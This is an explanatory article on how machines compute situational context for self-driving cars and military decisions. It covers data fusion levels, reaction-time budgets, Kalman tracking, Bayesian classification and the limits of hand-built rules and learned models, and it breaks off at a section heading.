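# Situational assessment: how machines compute context for time-critical military and driving decisions

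## What is situational assessment, and what is the context that a machine computes?

Situational assessment is the process of using detected objects and background knowledge to work out how those objects relate to one another, what is happening and what is likely to happen next. It comes between detection, which produces a list of objects and their positions, and decision, which produces an action. Engineers build it into self-driving cars, air defence systems and military command software. The subject grew out of data fusion, a branch of engineering that combines reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate, and human-factors research, which studies how pilots, drivers and operators keep track of what is around them.

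A car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour) in the right-hand lane of a freeway. An orange cone stands at the right edge of the lane, 100 metres ahead. Eleven more stand beyond it, each a little further to the left, and the last is on the line between this lane and the next. The car's cameras and its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, detect all twelve, and the software records a label, a position and a speed of zero for each. The important fact, that the lane is closed and the car will reach the first cone in four seconds, is not in any of the twelve records.

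A human driver can tell from the slanting row of cones that the lane is closed, because the row is a convention. According to *TTC Zone Channelizing Devices*, a chapter of California's traffic control manual, cones warn road users of work near the road and guide them from one lane to another. A single cone may not mark a closure, since it might have fallen off a truck. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon University collected more than 7,000 images of roadworks from 18 US cities, they had to label each scene as an active work zone, an inactive one or unsure, because a cone in a parking lot, for example, does not mean that a road is closed. *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) also describes a worker who holds up a STOP sign and then switches it to SLOW as a truck passes. A detector finds a worker and a sign in both frames, but the instruction to the approaching car has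 changed from stopping to proceeding slowly.

Real cars have failed in the scene with the cones. On May 18, 2026, seven driverless Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones that marked a lane closure and entered freeway lanes with active construction. The cars had presumably located the cones, since they steered between them. Waymo attributed the failure to software that wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both, in its recall notice to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo updated the software in June, but three more of its cars entered an active closure on November 5, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

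Research models show a similar gap. *WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that vision-language models, which process images and text together, detect cones and barriers but still reason from the familiar cues of ordinary driving, such as traffic lights. Training a model on written explanations that connected the roadwork objects to the driver's decision cut the average error of its predicted path by 9.0 percent, so the missing connection does contribute to the error, though supplying it in words brought only a modest improvement.

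### Context

Context here means the surrounding facts that change what a detected object or event means and what one should do about it. In *Perspectives on Information Fusion* (2023), Jesús García and Lauro Snidaro write that computer scientists have used the word for decades without agreeing on a definition, because its applications are so diverse. They cite a definition from the data fusion theorist Alan Steinberg, in which a situation *s* is a set of relationships and a context *c* is the subset of *s* that helps to estimate some set of unknown variables *X*.

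For the car, *X* might be a yes-or-no variable for whether the right lane is open. Then *c* includes the slant of the row, a flashing arrow board and the workers beyond it. If *X* is instead the distance the car needs to stop, *c* includes wet asphalt but not the arrow board. What counts as context depends on what the system is trying to find out, so the system cannot gather it once and for all. Some context also comes from stored data, which goes out of date. *WZPlanner* (2026), a paper on path planning through roadworks, starts from the problem that a car's onboard map may not show a lane closure.

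### The argument that machines must compute it

*Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and Human-Machine Teams* (Lawless, Mittu and colleagues, 2019), an editorial in *AI Magazine*, defines situational assessment as the "determination of context computationally". Lawless and three researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory argue that it is increasingly important because military situations and self-driving cars both require information processing faster than humans can manage. They cite drone swarms, hypersonic missiles and the US Department of Defense's shift towards real-time operations, and ask what will happen if contexts come to change so rapidly that AI systems alone must determine them. In some cases they would have the machine take over from a person in distress, such as a fighter pilot who loses consciousness under high gravitational forces.

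The argument requires that the time available be shorter than a person needs and that the machine's reading of the situation be good enough to act on. Lawless and colleagues support the first premise with examples, chiefly the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, where they believe the car outpaced its operator. They offer much less support for the second. Their nuclear example, the Soviet false alarm of 1983, is evidence against it, since the computer was quick but wrong and an officer supplied the context.

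Shared context is a reading of the situation that all members of a team, people and machines alike, hold in common. A car that has computed the lane closure does not share that context with a supervising driver who is looking at a phone. Lawless and colleagues write that what shared context means computationally, and whether it affects the performance of systems, is "not yet settled". They also suggest that if a program automatically finds the situation that improves performance, it may not matter whether the context is real or illusory. An illusory context is tolerable in a car that mistakes a row of leftover cones for a closure and changes lanes unnecessarily, but much harder to accept in a weapon.

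They also equate context with assessment rather loosely. On Steinberg's definition, context is what one uses to settle a question, while assessment is the process that uses context and also produces more of it. Once the car's software has concluded that the car is approaching roadworks, that conclusion becomes context for identifying the next blurred orange shape, which is now more likely to be a worker's vest.

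### Assessment and awareness

Writers often use "situational assessment" and "situation awareness" interchangeably. The standard account of awareness comes from Endsley's 1995 paper on how people make decisions in changing environments, *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. Salerno, Hinman and colleagues (2003) explain in *Information Fusion for Situational Awareness* that Endsley treats awareness as a state of knowledge and assessment as the process that leads to it. The state has three levels.

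- Perception answers the question "What are the current facts?" The driver sees cones, an arrow board and a truck in the left mirror.
- Comprehension answers "What is actually going on?" The lane is closing, and it is the driver's own lane.
- Projection answers "What is most likely to happen if...?" If the car keeps its speed, the truck will be alongside just when the driver needs the gap.

The questions come from McGuinness and Foy, who added a fourth level, resolution, which means working out exactly what to do. Comprehension depends on goals as well as facts. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) describes it as integrating pieces of information and determining their relevance to a particular operator's goals. For example, the cones are an obstacle to the driver, but they protect the worker standing behind them.

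Endsley names attention and working memory as critical limits on a person's ability to take in and interpret information. These limits are much of the reason the argument from speed is persuasive, but they also restrict how much a fast machine can help a person. A computer's correct estimate does not help a driver who has not taken it in. It is therefore useful to reserve the word "awareness" for people and to call what a machine produces an estimate. The literature does not always make this distinction. Lawless and colleagues note that authors in *AI Magazine* have commonly defined context as situational awareness. Engineers also shorten situation assessment to SA, which human-factors researchers use for situational awareness. *Issues and Challenges in Situation Assessment (Level 2 Fusion)* (Blasch, Kadar and colleagues, 2006) uses the same abbreviation, though it lists among the open questions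 how a system should present what it has collected to "an attention constrained user".

### The data fusion levels

Endsley's levels describe what a person knows. To divide up the machine's work, engineers use the JDL model, which a subgroup of the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US defence research committee, devised in the late 1980s. Five people who developed and revised the model recall in ISIF's magazine, "We made it up," and they and others have kept changing it. *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II*, by Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, separates the levels by what each one estimates. For the cones, the outputs might look like this.

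| Level | What it estimates | Output for the cones |
|---|---|---|
| 0, signal | Patterns in raw sensor data | An orange patch with white bands; a cluster of laser returns at 100 metres |
| 1, object | Identity, position and motion of single things | Twelve tracks, each labelled "cone" and stationary |
| 2, situation | Relations among things, and the whole they form | The cones form one row; the row closes the right lane; this is a work zone |
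| 3, impact | Likely developments and their consequences | On its present course the car crosses the row in about four seconds and endangers workers |
| 4, process | The system's own performance, and what to sense next | A truck hides the far end of the row; confidence there is low; keep a camera on it |

A track is the system's running record of one object's position, motion and identity. Perception corresponds roughly to levels 0 and 1 of this scheme, comprehension to level 2 and projection to level 3. Level 4 concerns the machine's own workings, so it has no counterpart in Endsley's model. Situational assessment, as defined at the start, covers levels 2 and 3.

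Understanding the opening scene requires the step from level 1 to level 2, which software cannot make just by tracking single objects more. In *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*, Steinberg gives the example that one cannot infer that *x* is married to *y* from the fact that *x* is healthy, wealthy and wise. Likewise, a complete description of each cone leaves out what the cones do together. Steinberg sorts relations into logical, physical, functional, conventional and cognitive, and most of them are not directly observable. The spacing of the cones is a physical relation, which a lidar can measure. The cones also mark a boundary, which is a functional relation. Drivers must respect that boundary, which is conventional, and the truck driver may or may not have noticed the car, which is cognitive. Software has to infer these last three from what the objects are and how they behave.

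Steinberg writes each conclusion of this kind as a unit of information called an infon:

(*r*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *h*, *k*, *p*)

Here *r* is a relation, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the things it relates, *h* is a place, *k* a time and *p* a probability. The closure might be written as (closes, cone row, right lane, 100 metres ahead, now, 0.95). A situation is a set of infons, and one infon can contain another, so the notation can also express "the truck driver believes that the right lane is open". Time matters as much as place. Most software for recognising work zones analyses one camera frame at a time, and *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) criticises this for missing whether the car is approaching, entering, passing through or leaving the zone.

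Military systems use the same levels, but the situations are harder to assess. At level 2, a fire-control radar and several missile launchers may together form an air defence battery, so a system that has found the radar has reason to look for launchers it has not yet detected. At level 3, Steinberg adopts a definition of threat as the product of capability, opportunity and intent. Sensors provide some evidence of capability and opportunity, but they cannot observe intent directly because it is a state of mind. Road crews set out cones to inform drivers, whereas an opponent may use decoys and jamming to mislead the system.

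The developers of the numbered levels never intended them as steps in a fixed order. Llinas and colleagues point out that a system can estimate impact directly from single objects. For example, it can brake for a cone in its path without identifying roadworks. The developers writing for ISIF add that machine learning may infer situations directly from measurements. A driving network trained to turn camera images into a steering path may therefore avoid the cones without explicitly reporting that the lane is closed, which gives a person less information for checking how it interpreted the scene. The level labels are also used inconsistently. Passmore, in *Reclassifying Fusion*, counts at least ten naming schemes in concurrent use, and in some of them "Level 2" means the fusion of features or decisions rather than the assessment of situations.

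### Who acts on the assessment

Once a machine has assessed a situation, most systems use one of three arrangements for deciding what to do. A person may decide on the machine's advice, as when a car displays a warning that the right lane is closed and the driver steers. A person may hold a veto, as when the car announces a lane change and makes it unless the driver cancels. Or the machine may act alone, as when a driverless car changes lanes with nobody at the wheel.

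Military writers usually speak of a human in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. These arrangements make different demands on awareness. A driver who acts on the car's advice must understand the scene before changing lanes, so late understanding delays the lane change. When the car changes lanes unless the driver vetoes it, a driver who has not yet understood the scene has in effect approved the manoeuvre.

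## Does the assessment have to be faster than a person?

The car approaching the cones had four seconds before it reached the first of them. Whether four seconds is too short for a person depends on what has to fit into it:

sensing + assessing + deciding + acting ≤ *T*

*T* is the time from when a hazard comes into view to when it does harm. Subtracting the time needed for sensing and acting leaves the time budget, which runs from the first usable detection to the last moment at which an action still helps. Assessment and decision must fit within this budget. Lawless and colleagues assume that a person's assessment and decision take longer than the budget allows, while a machine's do not. Whether this is true can be calculated, and the answer differs from case to case.

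### A car at 45 miles an hour

A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from a speed *v* travels *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. At its original speed it would have covered that distance in *v*/(2*a*) seconds, so it must start braking at least that long before it would otherwise collide. Traffic engineers call the time left before a collision, if neither party changes speed, the time to collision.

At 45 mph (20.1 metres per second) and a braking rate of 7 m/s², the warning needed, *v*/(2*a*), is 1.44 seconds, or 29 metres of road. That braking rate is realistic for an emergency on dry pavement. *Engineering and Technical Concepts*, a chapter from the US Federal Highway Administration, reports that most vehicles can brake at 0.7 g (6.9 m/s²) or better. If a person first needs 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels another 30 metres before braking, and the warning needed rises to about 2.9 seconds,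 or 59 metres.

Faster assessment can prevent a collision when a pedestrian steps out between 29 and 59 metres ahead, because only a computer can stop the car in time. At 40 metres, for example, a car that brakes within half a second stops short of the pedestrian, while a driver who takes 1.5 seconds hits the pedestrian at about 36 mph. At 70 metres, an attentive person can also stop in time. At 20 metres, neither a person nor a computer can, although earlier braking still makes the impact less severe.

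The figure of 1.5 seconds is roughly right for an alert driver. *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis of a Surround View Monitoring (SVM)-Based Pedestrian Detection* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an average of 1.25 to 1.5 seconds in normal driving, and FHWA gives a normal range of 0.75 to 1.5. Road designers assume 2.5 seconds to cover more than 90 percent of drivers. The National Academies' *Sight Distance* (2025) warns against treating any such value as a fixed human attribute, because it depends on lighting, clutter, age and, above all, whether the driver expects the obstacle. At 45 mph the differences are as follows.

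| Case | Reaction time | Braking rate | Warning needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction delay, hard braking | 0 s | 7.0 m/s² | 1.4 s |
| Alert person, hard braking | 1.5 s | 7.0 m/s² | 2.9 s |
| Unexpected obstacle, good visibility (National Academies) | 1.6 s | 5.4 m/s² | 3.5 s |
| Road designers' assumption (FHWA) | 2.5 s | 3.4 m/s² | 5.5 s |
| Unexpected obstacle, poor visibility (National Academies) | 5 s or more | 5.4 m/s² | 6.9 s or more |

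Much of a person's reaction time is spent assessing the situation. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, built a computer model of a driver who keeps to the current plan until enough surprise has accumulated to justify a new one. In one simulation, with both cars at 15 metres per second, the simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive that the car ahead was braking, but only 0.2 seconds to move a foot between the pedals. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that in real traffic it is often unclear when a reaction time begins. A driver who has watched a truck drift towards the line for three seconds may already be slowing when it crosses.

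A collision in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026 shows how a fraction of a second can change the speed of an impact. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a driverless Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph when a nine-year-old crossed quickly from between two stopped vehicles. The child reported minor injuries. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo puts the speed at contact below 6 mph and estimates, using its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If both braked at 7 m/s², the car would have started braking about 0.3 seconds earlier than the human driver.

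A slightly slower approach would have helped even more. Braking from 17 to 6 mph takes the same distance as stopping from 15.9 mph, since 17² − 6² ≈ 15.9². A car that began braking equally hard at the same point, but from 15 mph, would therefore have stopped short of the child. The 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before the crash site, where the limit was 25 mph. When NHTSA (2026) opened its investigation, it noted that the collision happened during school drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. All this context could have justified slowing down before the child appeared. Good assessment can therefore increase the time available to respond, as well as use less of it.

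The crash that Lawless and colleagues mainly rely on supports their premise less well than they suggest. By their account, the Uber car in Tempe detected the pedestrian 6 seconds before impact but selected emergency braking only at 1.3 seconds, when the emergency brakes were not operational. The car was travelling at close to 45 mph, and at that speed an alert driver in good visibility needs about half as much warning as the first detection gave. It was dark, and a person relying on eyesight alone might have needed all six seconds or more. But the software took 4.7 seconds to decide to brake, and by then a full stop was barely possible. Being faster than an operator who began braking after the impact is a low standard. An earlier correct assessment, or a prompt warning to the operator, would have mattered more than raw speed.

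Crash statistics favour driverless cars but do not isolate the effect of reaction time. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that driverless Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Quick braking probably contributes, and longer following distances and the absence of distraction may too. Other drivers also rear-ended the Waymo cars 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, which a fast reaction to the road ahead does not readily explain.

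### A missile over the horizon

For a warship, the limit on warning time is often the curve of the Earth. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the sea hides a low-flying missile until it is close. If the radar antenna is at height *h*₁ and the missile at height *h*₂, both in metres, the greatest distance in kilometres at which the radar can detect the missile is

*R* = 4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

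This formula is the metric form of a rule in *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight*, a page of the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (1997). The constant allows for the slight bending of radio waves in the atmosphere. An antenna at 20 metres can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. The missile covers that distance in 90 seconds at Mach 0.9 and in 27 seconds at Mach 3. These times are upper limits, because reflections from the sea surface can hide the missile for longer.

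The interceptor's flight takes up some of this time. Suppose, for illustration, that the ship must destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away and that its interceptor averages Mach 2.5. The interceptor needs six seconds to fly that far, which leaves about 68 seconds for sensing, assessing and deciding against the Mach 0.9 missile, and 16 seconds against the Mach 3 one. Sixteen seconds is enough for a person to approve a launch but hardly enough to investigate a doubtful track. If the commander also wants time for a second shot in case the first misses, about 60 seconds remain against the slower missile and about 3 against the faster, even if the ship detects the miss instantly.

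For the Mach 3 missile, then, the assessment does have to be faster than a person. A crew that assesses the track itself loses the second shot and may lose the first. Against the slower missile, a trained crew has time to consider at least some of the evidence. Earlier sensing also helps, as it does in the school zone. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres has a horizon of about 235 kilometres for the Mach 3 missile, which gives nearly four minutes of warning if the radar can distinguish the missile from the sea beneath it.

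### Seconds, minutes and days

Physics limits assessments for collision avoidance and missile defence to seconds, but other military assessments can take minutes. A truck carrying a missile launcher at 60 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within a kilometre of its last known position after one minute and within five kilometres after five, so the search area grows from about 3 to 79 square kilometres. An intercontinental ballistic missile takes around half an hour to arrive, though detection and passing on orders use up part of that. Software is useful in these cases because it can search more data than a person can in the time available, but a person can still question a single conclusion. The Soviet officer who dismissed the false alarm of 1983 had enough time to doubt his computer and telephone his superior.

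Fixed targets and campaign planning usually leave hours or days for assessment, because a bridge or a headquarters building will be in the same place tomorrow. If reviewers are short of time, it is because they have too many targets to review. If *n* teams each work *H* hours to review *N* targets, they can spend an average of *nH*/*N* team-hours on each one. Ten teams working round the clock have about 14 minutes per target if the commander wants 1,000 targets a day, and 2.4 hours if the commander wants 100. The strike at Minab, in Iran, in 2026 hit a fixed target, which would still have been there after a longer check.

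Some fixed targets do have deadlines. Enemy aircraft may be about to leave an airfield, or an air defence radar may have to be out of action before the attacker's own aircraft arrive. The enemy decides when its aircraft leave, but the radar deadline comes from the attacker's own plan. When someone calls a military decision time-critical, it is therefore worth asking what would be lost by waiting an hour and who set the schedule.

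### The argument for tempo

Armed forces often have a reason to choose a demanding schedule, usually explained with the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, which the US Air Force officer John Boyd developed. Each side observes the situation, orients itself by working out what the observations mean, decides, acts, and then observes the result. Situational assessment belongs mainly to orientation. If one side completes the loop in 10 minutes and the other in 30, the faster side has time to act three times by the time the slower side acts on what it observed, so the slower side may be responding to a situation that no longer exists.

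Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, accepts much of this argument in an April 2026 paper, even though the paper defends human control. ARI calls the faster side's advantage structural and says AI speeds up observation and orientation in particular. It reports that automated targeting let US forces strike at a tempo in the 2026 war with Iran that human targeting alone could not have sustained. Retired general John Allen and technology executive Amir Husain took the idea further in 2017 with "hyperwar", a conflict in which human decision making is "almost entirely absent" from the loop. The American Security Project quotes their definition in *Hyperwar* but still expects people to keep the strategic decisions while machines make the tactical ones.

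The argument for tempo is strongest against an opponent who can use the time, for example by moving launchers or dispersing aircraft. It is a weak reason for rushing a decision about a single building. A force can also postpone doubtful cases without slowing its campaign, as long as it has enough well-understood targets to attack in the meantime.

Speed is also valuable only if the assessment is right. If a correct action gains *G*, a mistaken one costs *L*, and a proportion *p* of the assessments is right, then *N* actions are worth on average

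*N*[*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*]

A faster loop increases *N*, which multiplies the benefit when the expression in brackets is positive and the damage when it is negative. Haste may also reduce *p* by leaving less time for checking, and a mistaken strike changes the situation that the attacker must assess next. American Security Project quotes the editor Patrick Tucker's warning that the thing to fear in AI is its "being fast and stupid". ARI similarly argues that the speed and volume that make automation attractive also weaken human oversight and let errors spread before anyone catches them. A slow assessment is still unsafe for the ship with three seconds to spare, because even a correct answer is useless if it comes after the missile arrives.

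ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defences. It argues, partly from a laboratory study of drivers, that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding and gain little after about seven. The exemption is necessary because the ship would lose its second shot at the Mach 3 missile if it had to wait five seconds. But five seconds is much too short to find out who is inside a fixed building, and the attacker may have had days to do so.

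## How is a situation computed from sensor data?

A ship with 16 seconds to assess a fast missile needs a computer that can turn radar echoes into a judgement about what is approaching and why. The calculation usually has six steps: detecting objects, matching new detections to objects already on record, estimating their motion, classifying them, inferring their relations and intentions, and predicting what they will do next. The early steps rely mostly on physics and statistics, while the later ones depend increasingly on assumptions about how people behave and on quantities that the ship's sensors cannot measure.

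### From echoes to tracks

A radar registers a detection when the echo from one small patch of sky exceeds a threshold. If it examines a million patches per sweep and noise alone exceeds the threshold in one patch in a million, it produces about one false detection per sweep. A lower threshold would reveal fainter missiles but leave more false detections for later steps to sort out. Designers of camera software face the same choice when the detector gives each object a confidence score and they decide which scores are too low to use.

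To calculate an object's speed and direction, the software must work out which detections in successive sweeps came from that object, a step called data association. *Attention-Bayesian Hybrid Approach to Modular Multiple Particle Tracking* (2025) describes a common procedure. The software predicts where each tracked object should appear and measures the distance from every prediction to every new detection. It then finds the set of pairs with the smallest total distance and discards any pair that is too far apart. The software uses each matched detection to update that object's track and starts a new track for each unmatched detection. It deletes any track that has gone too long without a match.

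A Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, usually computes both the prediction and the update. Suppose the ship's computer estimates that an aircraft is 30,000 metres away and closing at 250 metres per second. The range estimate has a standard deviation, or typical error, of 30 metres.

In the predict step, the filter calculates that the aircraft should be at 29,500 metres two seconds later. This prediction is less certain than the previous estimate because the aircraft may have changed speed. If that possibility adds 700 to the variance (the square of the standard deviation), the variance rises from 900 to 1,600 and the standard deviation from 30 to 40 metres.

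In the update step, the filter corrects the prediction with a new measurement. The radar measures 29,450 metres, again with a standard deviation of 30 metres and so a variance of 900. The filter moves its estimate part of the way from the prediction towards the measurement. The fraction, called the gain, depends on how uncertain each of them is:

gain = 1,600/(1,600 + 900) = 0.64

new estimate = 29,500 + 0.64 × (29,450 − 29,500) = 29,468 metres

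new variance = (1 − 0.64) × 1,600 = 576

The new standard deviation is 24 metres, smaller than that of the prediction or the measurement alone. A full filter estimates position and speed together, so the 50-metre discrepancy would also raise the estimated closing speed a little. The next update needs only the latest estimate and its variance, so the computer does not have to reprocess old echoes. The estimate is the best possible if the errors are random and bell-shaped and the motion follows the filter's simple equations, which it does not when an aircraft turns hard.

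The same numbers determine the gate, which is the region where the software accepts a detection as belonging to the track. The difference between predicted and measured range has a variance of 1,600 + 900 = 2,500, so its standard deviation is 50 metres. A gate that admits 99 percent of true detections extends about 129 metres on either side of the prediction. The measurement at 29,450 metres is well inside it.

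If a second aircraft is flying nearby, the radar may return another detection at 29,580 metres, which is also inside the gate. The simplest software uses the detection nearer the predicted position. Probabilistic data association instead blends the two. Assuming one of them is the tracked aircraft, the weights here are about 69 and 31 percent, the estimate becomes 29,494 metres, and its standard deviation grows to about 45 metres. This increase reflects the ambiguity, but there may be no aircraft at the blended position. Multiple-hypothesis tracking keeps both pairings as separate histories until later sweeps show which fits better, but this takes much more computation.

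### Classification and the base rate

A system that tracks an aircraft or ship must still work out whose it is. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller, 2018) describes the standard military method. Each source produces a declaration, for example that it has or has not received a ship's identification signal. A stored table gives the probability of that declaration for each kind of object. The software translates these probabilities into a common set of classes, such as own, enemy and non-aligned forces, and multiplies the probabilities from all the sources for each class. This is valid only if the sources' errors are independent. Finally, the software multiplies each result by the base rate of that class, which the standard calls the Force Mix Ratio, and scales the results to add up to one.

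With only two classes, hostile and harmless, the last step reduces to a short form of Bayes' theorem:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the aircraft is descending towards the ship, and that half of hostile aircraft would do this but only 1 percent of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio for "hostile" is then 50. If 1 in 1,000 aircraft in the area is hostile, the odds before the evidence are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 50 gives 50 to 999, a probability of 4.8 percent. If 1 in 10 is hostile, the same radar contact gives odds of 50 to 9, a probability of 85 percent.

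Counting aircraft shows why the first result is so low despite the strong evidence. Of 100,000 aircraft at the lower base rate, 100 are hostile, and 50 of those descend towards the ship. Of the 99,900 harmless aircraft, 999 also descend towards it, so only about 5% of the descending aircraft are hostile.

Changing the base rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 multiplies the odds by 111. A second, independent sensor would need a likelihood ratio of 111, more than twice that of the first, to have the same effect. The base rate is therefore an important part of the context, but the ship's computer cannot measure it. Somebody has to choose which aircraft to count, such as all those that crossed the region in the past year or only those that approached warships in the week after an attack. Flight schedules support a low figure, while an intelligence warning supports a high one. The figure an officer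 enters largely determines the computer's assessment of a descending aircraft, and the officer may enter it days before one appears.

The warning must also be independent of the radar contact. If the officer raised the base rate because another ship had reported the same aircraft, the calculation counts one piece of evidence twice. Llinas and colleagues list this double-counting, or rumour propagation, among the main hazards of networks where many stations share estimates. If two reports of the same evidence each have a likelihood ratio of 50, treating them as independent gives a combined ratio of 2,500. At the lower base rate, that raises the probability from 4.8 to 71 percent without any new evidence. Llinas and colleagues propose attaching a pedigree to each message, containing the information the receiving station needs to process it correctly. For a similar reason, Bodenmüller prefers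 that systems exchange likelihoods, since a station that receives only a final identification cannot assess the grounds for it.

Bodenmüller's process partly guards against a bad base rate by alerting the operator when the combined evidence strongly favours a class that the base rate makes very unlikely. The software then recommends a label, such as "suspect" or "hostile", based on the probabilities and how serious each possible mistake would be. It rates the seriousness of mistakes differently in peacetime and in a period of tension, so the label can change even when the probabilities stay the same.

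Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, allows the base rate to be left unspecified. A Bayesian calculation must divide all the probability among individual classes, but Dempster-Shafer software can assign some of the weight to a group of classes without dividing it further. If a sensor supports "hostile" with a weight of 0.6 and provides no other information, the remaining 0.4 goes to "hostile or harmless". The belief in "hostile" is then 0.6, and its plausibility, the most that the evidence allows, is 1. The belief in "harmless" is 0, and its plausibility is 0.4. Unlike a single probability, the gap between belief and plausibility shows how much is unknown.

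To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies their weights, discards the contradictory combinations and scales up the rest. Lotfi Zadeh pointed out that this can give badly wrong results when sources disagree. Suppose one source gives 0.99 to "fighter" and 0.01 to "helicopter", while another gives 0.99 to "airliner" and 0.01 to "helicopter". The only combination without a contradiction is "helicopter", so the rule gives it a weight of 1. Multiplying Bayesian likelihoods with the same zeros gives the same answer, so the mistake lies partly in ruling out any class completely. If flight records show that hostile aircraft are rare, software that leaves out this base rate will also raise more false alarms.

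### Relations and intentions

In tracking, a gate limits which detections could matter to a track. Steinberg points out that situations have no constraint this strong, because evidence about them can come from anywhere, including documents and news reports. Physics also limits an aircraft's motion far more tightly than anything limits its pilot's intentions. To infer relations and intentions, software therefore needs a model of how situations work, such as a Bayesian network, a set of logical rules or a model learned from examples.

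A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow is a dependence between facts. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the facts it depends on. For the descending aircraft, arrows could run to "descends towards the ship" from both "hostile" and "the ship lies under an airport approach". If the ship lies under an approach, perhaps a quarter of harmless aircraft descend towards it instead of 1 percent, and the likelihood ratio falls from 50 to 2. Context therefore affects the strength of the evidence as well as the base rate.

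| Probability that the aircraft is hostile | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Open sea (likelihood ratio 50) | 4.8% | 85% |
| Under an airport approach (likelihood ratio 2) | 0.2% | 18% |

Larger networks update by passing messages between neighbouring nodes. In the scheme that Steinberg uses, the belief that a node is in state *x* is

*b*(*x*) = *k* *φ*(*x*) *m*₁(*x*) *m*₂(*x*) … *m*ₙ(*x*)

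Here *φ*(*x*) is the local evidence for *x*, each *m* is a message that carries the evidence from one neighbour's side of the network, and *k* makes the beliefs add up to one. For example, sighting a missile launcher raises the probability that an air defence battery is present, which raises the probability that an unidentified radar nearby belongs to it. The result is exact if the network has no loops, but only approximate if it does, because evidence can travel back to where it started.

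The main weakness of Bayesian networks is that designers must think of the relevant facts in advance and fill in the tables. A node that depends on ten yes-or-no facts needs 1,024 rows, and there may be no data for most of them. If the designers overlooked the airport, the network will give 85 percent instead of 18. *Hypothesis Management in Situation-Specific Network Construction* (2013) describes software that assembles a network for each situation and prunes improbable hypotheses. This keeps the network small, but it does not help with a tactic that nobody has modelled.

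Logical methods start from explicit definitions. Many build on situation theory, which Jon Barwise and John Perry set out in *Situations and Attitudes* (1983) to explain how language carries information. They analysed meaning in terms of situations, which are limited parts of the world, so they did not need a complete description of everything. A situation determines the answers to some questions but not to most. The scene on the freeway, for example, determines whether the right lane is closed but not whether the next exit is. One kind of situation can also carry information about another through a regular connection, which Barwise and Perry call a constraint, as when smoke means fire or a slanting row of cones means a closed lane.

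In 2009, Mieczyslaw Kokar, Christopher Matheus and Kenneth Baclawski turned this theory into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. They wrote it in OWL, a standard language that general reasoning software can process. Given suitable rules, such software can infer from the links between a radar and two launchers that they form one battery, and a person can inspect each step of the reasoning.

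The conclusions depend heavily on the definitions. Llinas and colleagues give the example of a convoy, which one ontology might define as a cluster of vehicles and another as a whole with essential parts, including a lead vehicle. By the second definition, ten trucks without a lead vehicle are not a convoy. If cloud hides the lead vehicle, a system using that definition will miss a real convoy, so Llinas and colleagues would adapt each rule to what the sensors can observe. An opponent who knows the rule could also leave the lead vehicle out. Ordinary logic also treats its inputs as true, but sensors supply only probabilities. Steinberg's infons attach a probability to each relation, but the choice of reasoning method was still unsettled in 2006. That year, Blasch and colleagues, including Kokar, listed procedural versus logical reasoning about relations among the field's open issues.

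Hand-built networks and rules recognise only the situations somebody has described. In 2004 Llinas and colleagues argued that such methods would not be enough against adversaries whose tactics and targets are unpredictable. They proposed that analysts use data mining to find a pattern, such as the contacts and payments of one terrorist cell, and test it on further cases. Fusion software would then search for the pattern in live data.

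Neural networks can automate much of this discovery. During training, a network adjusts its internal weights until its outputs match a large set of examples, so nobody has to define a convoy. The network works well only if new cases resemble the training examples, which is easier to ensure for lane changes, which happen constantly, than for surprise attacks. A network may also learn an incidental feature. If every training image of a launcher shows desert, the network may partly be recognising sand, and it contains no written rules that people could inspect to find the mistake.

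Large language models can process sources that older systems could hardly use, such as radio transcripts, analysts' notes and news reports. A model can summarize the situation from hundreds of them in a paragraph, without anyone first converting them to a common format. However, the paragraph may omit the one report that contradicts the others, or describe a relation that no report mentions, and still read smoothly. The model may also count five reports that repeat one informant as five separate sources. One precaution is to have the model extract individual statements, each linked to its origin, and to combine them by an explicit method such as a Bayesian network.

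### Projecting forward

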